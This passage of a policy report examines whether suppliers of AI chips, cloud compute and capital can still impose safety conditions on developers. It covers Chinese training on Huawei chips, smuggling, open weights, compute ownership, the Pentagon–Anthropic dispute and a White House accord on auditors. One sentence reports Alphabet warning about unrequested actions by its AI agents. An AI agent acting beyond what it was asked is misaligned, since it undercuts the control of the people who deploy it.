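Meituan, a food delivery company, has a better case for having trained a model without American chips. In its description of *LongCat-2.0*, it says it did the full training run on "AI ASIC superpods," large clusters of specialized AI chips. Meituan did not name the maker, but The Standard reports in *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* that it used 50,000 domestic chips. TechRadar adds that Meituan used Huawei's software for communication between the chips, which suggests the chips were Huawei's Ascend. DePue found no sign of Nvidia in the released weights.

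LongCat-2.0 is about as large as V4-Pro. The standard estimate of training compute is six times the parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens:

LongCat-2.0: 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 0.97 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan reports that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days," which means at least 2 million. DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, or roughly 170,000 chip-days. On those figures, Meituan used at least 12 times as many chip-days for about the same amount of training. The comparison is rough because Meituan's figure is vague and DePue's assumes that Blackwell chips did all of V4-Pro's training. But it suggests that a Chinese developer can train a large model without Nvidia if it can get enough chips.

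In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Meituan cited scores of 58.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The result came about four years after the first US chip export controls, so the time needed to replace Nvidia was long but finite.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, and the most detailed ones date from 2025. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. Kessler was an official defending the controls, and Bloomberg was describing a production plan, so neither figure is a count of chips delivered.

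Some of those chips also contained foreign parts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, for companies that passed them to Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies. As that stock runs out, Huawei depends more on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government has never licensed their export to China. Instead, SMIC prints fine patterns by exposing each wafer several times with older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its capacity for its most advanced chips in 2026. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The Chinese government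 wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. SemiAnalysis calculated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, at most half the number Huawei planned. That month, Huawei announced that it would use memory of its own design in the Ascend 950. Shan and Patel found in October 2026 that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks met the target specification. Huawei sells the weaker ones in slower versions of the chip.

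Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs and can perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's system of 72 GB200s. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that CloudMatrix uses almost four times as much electricity as Nvidia's system, or about 2.3 times as much for the same work. The extra electricity matters less in China, where power is plentiful, than at OpenAI's data centers. But Huawei is short of chips, and it needs more than three 910Cs to do the work of one GB200.

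Software narrows the choice further. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that a widely used program for serving models supports fewer features on them than on Nvidia's.

### Nvidia chips abroad and smuggled chips

Chinese developers can also rent Nvidia chips outside China. The 2023 rules require a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, but a foreign cloud company can own the chips and rent them out. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. That is over 14 times as many as he thinks DeepSeek needed for V4-Pro.

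If a Chinese developer rents computing power abroad, its provider could cut it off within hours, as Oracle could with OpenAI at Abilene. The US government could also make the provider's next chip license depend on what its customers do. Renting therefore preserves some Western leverage that would disappear if the developer moved to Huawei chips. There is no public sign that a provider or the US government has used this leverage to demand safety tests.

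Smuggled chips give outsiders no such leverage. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Outsiders know little about the size of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

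Small leaks matter because a final training run can be small by American standards. If each of 2,500 Blackwell chips draws as much power as those in xAI's first cluster at Colossus 2, together they use about 5.5 MW, or 0.3 percent of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But developers need far more compute for experiments and serving users, so stopping every leak would still greatly limit them.

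### Whether the controls preserved leverage

Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed China to develop its own chips. He had an obvious interest in selling to China, but Huawei and DeepSeek's cooperation, Meituan's training run and Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 all support his argument. Once a developer can train on Huawei's chips, neither Nvidia nor the US government can attach conditions to its compute.

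Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese compute remains far behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that the chips Huawei produced that year would have about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 2 percent in 2027. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Nearly all the leading developers DePue examined still seem to begin training their models on Nvidia chips: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group on Blackwell, and Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun on Hopper.

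The size of China's gap with the United States depends on the measure. Huawei makes a small fraction of the world's AI compute, yet DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was only about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. V4-Pro was probably trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so its performance doesn't show that chips hardly matter, and it is weaker evidence for Huawei's independence than it first appeared.

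Both sides can be right about different periods. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers after 2022 and gave them and Beijing a stronger reason to pay for an alternative. China had already wanted its own chip industry for years, so Huawei would probably have built accelerators without the controls, but Chinese developers would have had less reason to use them despite their flaws.

The effect on safety depends largely on what the US government asked for while American chips were hard to replace. It restricted military use, limited the volume of chip sales and eventually took a share of Nvidia's revenue. It is not known to have offered any Chinese developer chips in exchange for testing its models or reporting serious incidents. Such an offer would have been difficult to enforce, and Beijing might have refused it, but it would have been more attractive in 2023 than after Meituan's success.

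Huawei, SMIC and the memory makers could refuse to supply a Chinese developer, and because of the shortage they could quickly sell that developer's share to someone else. None has announced a safety condition. The Chinese government has the strongest position because it controls imports and can direct domestic companies. It already requires security assessments, mostly concerned with content, for many public AI services, so it could impose a safety rule without using chip supply as leverage.

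### Open weights leave no single host to refuse

DeepSeek published V4's weights, so even a supplier that could stop it from training its next model couldn't withdraw V4. Meituan also published LongCat-2.0's weights, under a license that lets anyone use and modify them. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model and suitable hardware can keep using it without the developer's permission. By contrast, if Microsoft stopped hosting a closed OpenAI model, customers could get it only from companies that OpenAI had authorized.

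V4 soon ran on many kinds of hardware. Several Chinese chipmakers supported it on the day of its release, according to TrendForce. SemiAnalysis found that two popular free programs could run V4-Pro on Nvidia chips immediately. Nvidia (2026) also offers the model for use worldwide.

Smaller models need little equipment. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running V4-Flash on one server with four AMD MI250 chips, which launched in 2021. The server produced about 89 tokens a second for a single request and about 1,300 in total across 64 simultaneous requests. Closing a dangerous user's cloud account would not stop that user from buying such a server.

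Cloud providers still have some power over large-scale use, because a company running millions of AI agents needs a data center and a provider could refuse to supply one. Suppliers can also restrict the compute for training a successor model. But any safety condition on an open-weight model has to be imposed before the developer publishes it.

### Could OpenAI or Anthropic buy from Huawei?

For now, Huawei is not a realistic alternative to Nvidia for American developers. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with controlled American technology. An American developer that used the chips would also risk losing government contracts and exposing its model weights to theft.

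Huawei also has too few chips. If it met its plan to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, their combined 16-bit computing power would equal that of about 190,000 GB200s, fewer than the 220,000 GB200s and GB300s in xAI's first two clusters at Colossus 2. Chinese developers already want more chips than Huawei can supply, so a foreign order would have to compete with theirs, and Beijing could block it.

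If Huawei's output grows, developers in a country willing to risk American penalties might eventually buy from it, and Nvidia and Washington would then have less leverage there too. Companies outside China can already download and use Chinese models without buying Chinese hardware.

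## What the cases have in common, and whether private chokepoints are closing

OpenAI replaced reluctant lenders with a landlord fairly quickly. Meituan appears to have trained a large model without Nvidia chips, but not until about four years after the American export controls began. The table compares the eight cases and gives rough replacement times, which assume a compute shortage like that of 2026.

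| Case | Party bypassed | Who took its place | Who can still refuse | Time to replace them | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft, as exclusive cloud supplier | Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google | Microsoft, for machines it already supplies | Months | None on compute; a joint board once reviewed releases |
| Stargate | Banks that would not lend to OpenAI for its own sites | Oracle and its creditors | Oracle | Many months for several gigawatts | None published |
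| Ohio campus | Cloud companies, as operators of the machines | SB Energy as landlord, Nvidia as guarantor | Nvidia, for chips and the second half of the site | A year or more | None published |
| Colossus | Cloud companies and, at two buildings, the grid | xAI itself, with SpaceX's money | Nvidia, for new chips; a court, for the turbines | A year or more for chips | None from a supplier; governments pressed for limits on images |
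| SpaceX as landlord | Amazon and Google, in part | SpaceX | SpaceX, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | About six months | Musk claims a right to take compute back; the disclosed terms don't mention it |
| In-house chips | Nvidia, in part | Broadcom, TSMC, memory makers | TSMC above all | A year or more | None known |
| Gulf money and sites | Western investors, in part | MGX, QIA, Humain | The funds, before each round; the US government, for chips | Months for money, years for chips | None on models |
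| Chinese developers | Nvidia | Huawei and SMIC | Huawei and the Chinese government | Years | None from a supplier |

### Where the power to refuse went

Developers have more suppliers than they used to, but each supplier has lost less leverage than one might expect. OpenAI went from one exclusive cloud provider to at least five. If one withdrew during a shortage, the others would have few idle machines to replace the lost capacity, so any one of them could still disrupt OpenAI for months.

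Nvidia, Broadcom and Google now provide loans, leases or guarantees as well as selling chips. A developer that fell out with one of them could lose both chips and credit, though the supplier would also lose money if the developer failed.

Some companies that rent computing capacity to AI developers also compete with them, as SpaceX and Google do with Anthropic. A safety condition set by such a supplier would look fair only if someone else judged whether the developer had met it.

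Governments gained power in several areas where companies lost it. The US government decides which chips reach the Gulf, Beijing decides which American chips reach Chinese developers, and a federal judge could shut down xAI's turbines. Public bodies also won most of the noncommercial concessions on record. Two attorneys general secured the authority of OpenAI's safety committee, Memphis's utility made xAI agree to cut its power use on demand, and Indonesia and Malaysia got promises of further safeguards on Grok. These bodies had little or no revenue to lose by insisting, and each controlled something the developer wanted.

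### Who owns the chips that developers use

If developers were using ownership to reduce their dependence on suppliers, they should own a growing share of the compute they use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much compute five developers used in December 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, which convert each chip's 8-bit speed into a number of Nvidia H100s.

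| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

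The central estimates for the five developers total about 6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, account for 48 percent. The rest went to developers whose parent companies own most of the machines they use, so by the end of 2025 about half of the five developers' compute was already outside the control of independent cloud companies.

OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold in two years, and it rented nearly all of it. Anthropic reportedly planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but Anthropic's prospectus instead describes renting on a huge scale. xAI had been the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute. Since it joined SpaceX, the combined company has started renting compute to other developers, which further separates who owns compute from who uses it.

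Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five cloud and technology companies held 71 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Google DeepMind used less than a third of Google's compute, so Google could give it much more without anyone else's approval.

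Compute looks more like a chokepoint than it did in early 2024 because so few companies own it. But most of these owners would make poor enforcers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all develop large models, and three of them hold stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Oracle is not a major model developer, but it depends on OpenAI for a large part of its future revenue.

Ownership also doesn't free a company from its creditors. A company that owns a cluster outright can pledge it as collateral, and the lender might take the machines if the company stopped paying. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, and notes that outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centers.

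China offers little spare capacity to a developer seeking to avoid American suppliers. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, and their share had fallen over time. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, measured by rated speed. These figures exclude smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, but smugglers would have to bring in millions of chips to close the gap.

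Suppliers could gain leverage if the leading developers keep growing faster than the supply of chips. According to the 2025 figures, the five developers used about 30 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip supply. A developer that lost a supplier would then find almost no spare compute elsewhere, which would strengthen suppliers as long as demand held up.

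### The know-your-customer proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government use cloud companies to find out who was training the most powerful models. The idea came from banks, which must check their clients' identities. Microsoft had suggested something similar.

Under the scheme, the government would set a threshold for the number of operations a customer could perform before the rules applied. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations. They would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then order the companies to deny those customers service.

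Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than export controls, because a cloud company can stop service at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip. They expected the government to revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Cloud companies would also have to cooperate to catch customers who split their work among several providers.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took up part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to record details such as a foreign customer's name, address and means of payment. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

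The proposal would have done little to govern the developers in most of these cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American, so their suppliers would have had nothing to report about them. A Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them to ByteDance might also have fallen outside the rule, unless it was reselling an American cloud service.

The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still finish that part, though there is no sign that it has.

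### When the customer and the provider are one company

Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would give regulators no new information from Google about Google DeepMind. Egan and Heim noticed this gap and suggested that large companies that use their own compute might also have to monitor it and keep records, but they left the question to further research.

The useful information in such a case is how much compute the company used and for what. Google could report this more accurately than an outside cloud company could, because it can see its own code, but no outside party would have records to check the report against.

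Electricity use would give regulators a partial check. xAI's first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 processors, each capable of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If they ran at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform

110,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations

Biden's order had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, which this cluster could pass in about 11 days. The company supplying the power could therefore tell a regulator that xAI was able to train a model above the threshold, but not whether it had done so, trained several smaller models or spent the time answering users.

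Biden's order also required companies that owned a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second to report it, whether they rented it out or used it themselves. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus could perform about twice that at 8-bit precision, so xAI would have had to disclose the site and its capacity. The requirement ended when the order was revoked.

### How much time is left to set conditions

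One response to these changes is to press suppliers to set safety conditions now, before developers need those suppliers less. Egan and Heim made a related argument in 2023, that it was in America's interest for AI companies to keep renting cloud computing instead of buying their own hardware. But Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run to 2033 and 2036, and neither supplier can easily add a condition before its contract ends. OpenAI should have large numbers of its own chips by the end of 2027.

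This is less urgent than it sounds because, according to the ownership figures, OpenAI and Anthropic still rent nearly all their compute. They return to suppliers and investors for more every few months, and each new campus, loan or block of chips is another chance for one of those parties to ask for a condition. That chance is disappearing for particular contracts, but not yet for compute as a whole. Acting quickly would also achieve little unless a supplier wanted to set a condition, and no supplier's published terms contain one.

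It may make more sense to look for leverage at the companies that make chips and guarantee leases. Egan and Heim reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then running the startup Inflection, suggested in 2023 that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers that accept minimum safety standards. Such a condition could reach xAI, which doesn't rely on a cloud company that could refuse to serve it. Nvidia couldn't impose the condition on Google, which has its own TPUs, but TSMC could.

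This leverage is limited because chip sellers can't switch off machines they have already delivered, and guarantors lose much of their influence once they sign. Suleyman's proposal also relied on the government to make chip sellers refuse sales, so it would enforce public policy rather than leave the decision to Nvidia.

A more skeptical view is that little has been lost, because suppliers never used their leverage for safety. The public record mostly supports this. The Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI once ran comes closest to an exception, but Microsoft bypassed it. Still, a serious accident could have given a supplier a reason to start using its leverage for safety.

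Skeptics also assume that unused leverage does no harm. In 2026 the US government tried to use Anthropic's business partners against it because Anthropic had insisted on its own safety limits.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two because it believed that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

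On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Congress had created the supply chain designation to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries.

Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost Anthropic little revenue. Its main agreement there was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $19 billion that March, so the agreement made up at most about half a percent of its sales.

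Hegseth put pressure on Anthropic through its partners. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Following his words literally would have required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic and stop selling Claude. Amazon and Google had handled almost half of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and supplied most of its compute. In the terms of the leverage test, the Pentagon had a small L as a customer and tried to use the very large L of Anthropic's suppliers.

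The suppliers did not go that far. Hegseth's formal letter in March was much narrower than his announcement, covering only purchases for national security systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Google and Amazon also assured customers that they would still offer Claude for non-defense work, according to The Decoder. An industry group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote to Hegseth expressing concern.

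Part of the pressure still reached Anthropic. Some defense contractors told their employees to switch to other models. Lockheed Martin didn't depend on any single AI company, so it expected little disruption and had no strong reason to defend Anthropic.

Investors supported Anthropic but wanted the conflict to end. Reuters reported that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in touch with Anthropic executives, and that Dario Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive. Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized Pentagon officials. Others thought he couldn't give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his position. Investors also put pressure on the other side by lobbying their contacts in the Trump administration.

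In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She called the ban on dealings with contractors a "secondary boycott" that went beyond the law Hegseth had relied on. But a month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defense work.

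The courts disagreed about the danger. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the military had it, but the appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a model to refuse certain military tasks. A customer that depends on a supplier's model might well share that fear, whatever it thinks of the supplier's reasons.

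There is no sign that Anthropic gave up either limit, and by the third quarter its monthly revenue was about three and a half times the rate Reuters had reported in March. The government's pressure failed partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested in Anthropic or profited from selling Claude. These financial ties made them reluctant to abandon Anthropic after it set its own safety conditions. The same ties also make them reluctant to enforce such conditions themselves.

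The dispute complicates the claim that little is lost when suppliers lose leverage. A developer that is hard to pressure can ignore a careful supplier, but it can also resist a government that wants fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not have held out for long if its cloud providers had obeyed Hegseth's announcement, because it had almost no computers of its own. The case is weaker evidence of how suppliers behave without government pressure, since the push against Anthropic's limits came from the government.

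It may also discourage suppliers from setting conditions. As a supplier, Anthropic attached safety terms to its product and enforced them despite some harm to itself. A cloud company considering similar terms for its customers has now seen how the government might respond to terms it dislikes.

### Regulating the developer directly

A government could avoid relying on suppliers by placing duties on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose rules that apply to a company because of its size and activities. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Anthropic spent about four times that on compute for research and training alone in 2025, so it would have been covered, and would remain so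 if it moved from Amazon's data centers to its own.

They argue that rules based on a model's training compute go out of date too quickly. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold at the time. Models can also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

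Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training. A run may fail halfway and start again from a saved copy. A developer may use one model to produce data for another, or let a finished model keep learning from its users. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer these questions, but that the answers would soon be obsolete and might differ from state to state. The same difficulty affects the know-your-customer scheme, which also counts operations.

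A rule that covers the whole company can address dangers that a cloud provider would never see, such as an employee stealing a valuable algorithm, a developer quietly abolishing an internal safety check, or two models that are safe separately but dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

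A spending threshold could miss a developer that works cheaply. DeepSeek probably needed about 170,000 chip-days to train V4-Pro, which would cost about $16 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. Experiments and salaries would add much more, but a company could produce a capable model and stay well under $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration and say that legislators could change it or count spending on compute separately. No American threshold would apply to DeepSeek itself, because it is based in Hangzhou.

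The Pentagon dispute raises a harder problem, because a government with direct power over developers could use it to punish safety limits it dislikes. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the rules should require, so their proposal doesn't settle this. But a law can at least define an agency's powers and give developers a way to challenge how it uses them. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because officials had ignored the limits and procedures in the law they used. A developer has no comparable protection if officials privately persuade a cloud company not to renew the developer's contract.

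Cloud companies would still be useful under such a law, because a regulator could check a developer's account of its training against the cloud provider's billing records. For developers with their own data centers, the regulator would need inspectors or an auditor.

### Stock market listings as a source of money and information

A public share sale like SpaceX's gives a developer money from thousands of buyers, none of whom can stop the sale by refusing to buy. In OpenAI's private round of late 2026, by contrast, a small group of investors forced the price down. Once Anthropic lists its shares, it too will depend less on any one fund. The banks that manage an offering can still refuse to take part, and they have reason to check a company's claims because they may be liable for false ones. But they also compete for the fees.

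Listing also forces a company to publish information it would otherwise keep private. Anthropic's filings disclosed its minimum payments to cloud companies and the notice period in its SpaceX contracts. A regulator, lender or rival can use such details to work out how quickly a supplier could act. A listed developer would probably also have to disclose any safety condition that threatened a large share of its compute.

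Securities law gives shareholders more power over what a company says than over what it does. If a developer told investors that it tested every model before release and then skipped the tests, they could sue. If it warned them that it might release a dangerous model, they would have a much weaker case. Alphabet's October warning about unrequested actions by its AI agents, for example, protects the company from a claim that it hid the problem and leaves it free to decide how to respond.

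Public shareholders can't outvote the founders of Anthropic, SpaceX or Alphabet on a safety rule, but they can sell their shares, which makes later fundraising more expensive. A listing can therefore make a developer more sensitive to bad news. In March 2026 Reuters wrote that Anthropic's future share sales depended on growing business revenue, which is why the supply chain designation alarmed its investors.

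### The auditors due under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to set up internal safety controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding." Its text suggests that it might make sense to make these steps law later.

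The accord had no deadlines or penalties. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports that identified Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as the accord's main author. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both are among the largest suppliers of compute to OpenAI and Anthropic.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the six companies accepted deadlines in December. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. No deadline applies to the auditors' findings. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon memo justifying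 Anthropic's designation, is a vice chair of the government task force that negotiated the deadlines.

The auditors could confirm what a cloud company can't see, such as whether a developer has run a particular safety test. They could do the same at Google, which has no outside provider for Gemini's main training runs. A supplier that competes with its customer could also rely on the auditors' judgment instead of its own, which would make a safety condition harder to dismiss as a pretext.

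Financial auditors have power because others act on their reports. A company can't list its shares in the United States without audited accounts, and lenders usually require them. Nothing similar yet depends on an AI developer's safety audit. If a safety auditor found serious problems, the developer could keep training, and it might hire a different auditor the next year.

Private companies could change this without a new law. Nvidia, which has signed the accord, has yet to decide whether to guarantee the second half of the Ohio campus, and it could require a satisfactory audit of OpenAI before doing so. SpaceX and Google could require an audit of Anthropic when they next negotiate with it. The companies' published commitments under the accord concern their own controls and do not include asking for a customer's audit before supplying that customer.
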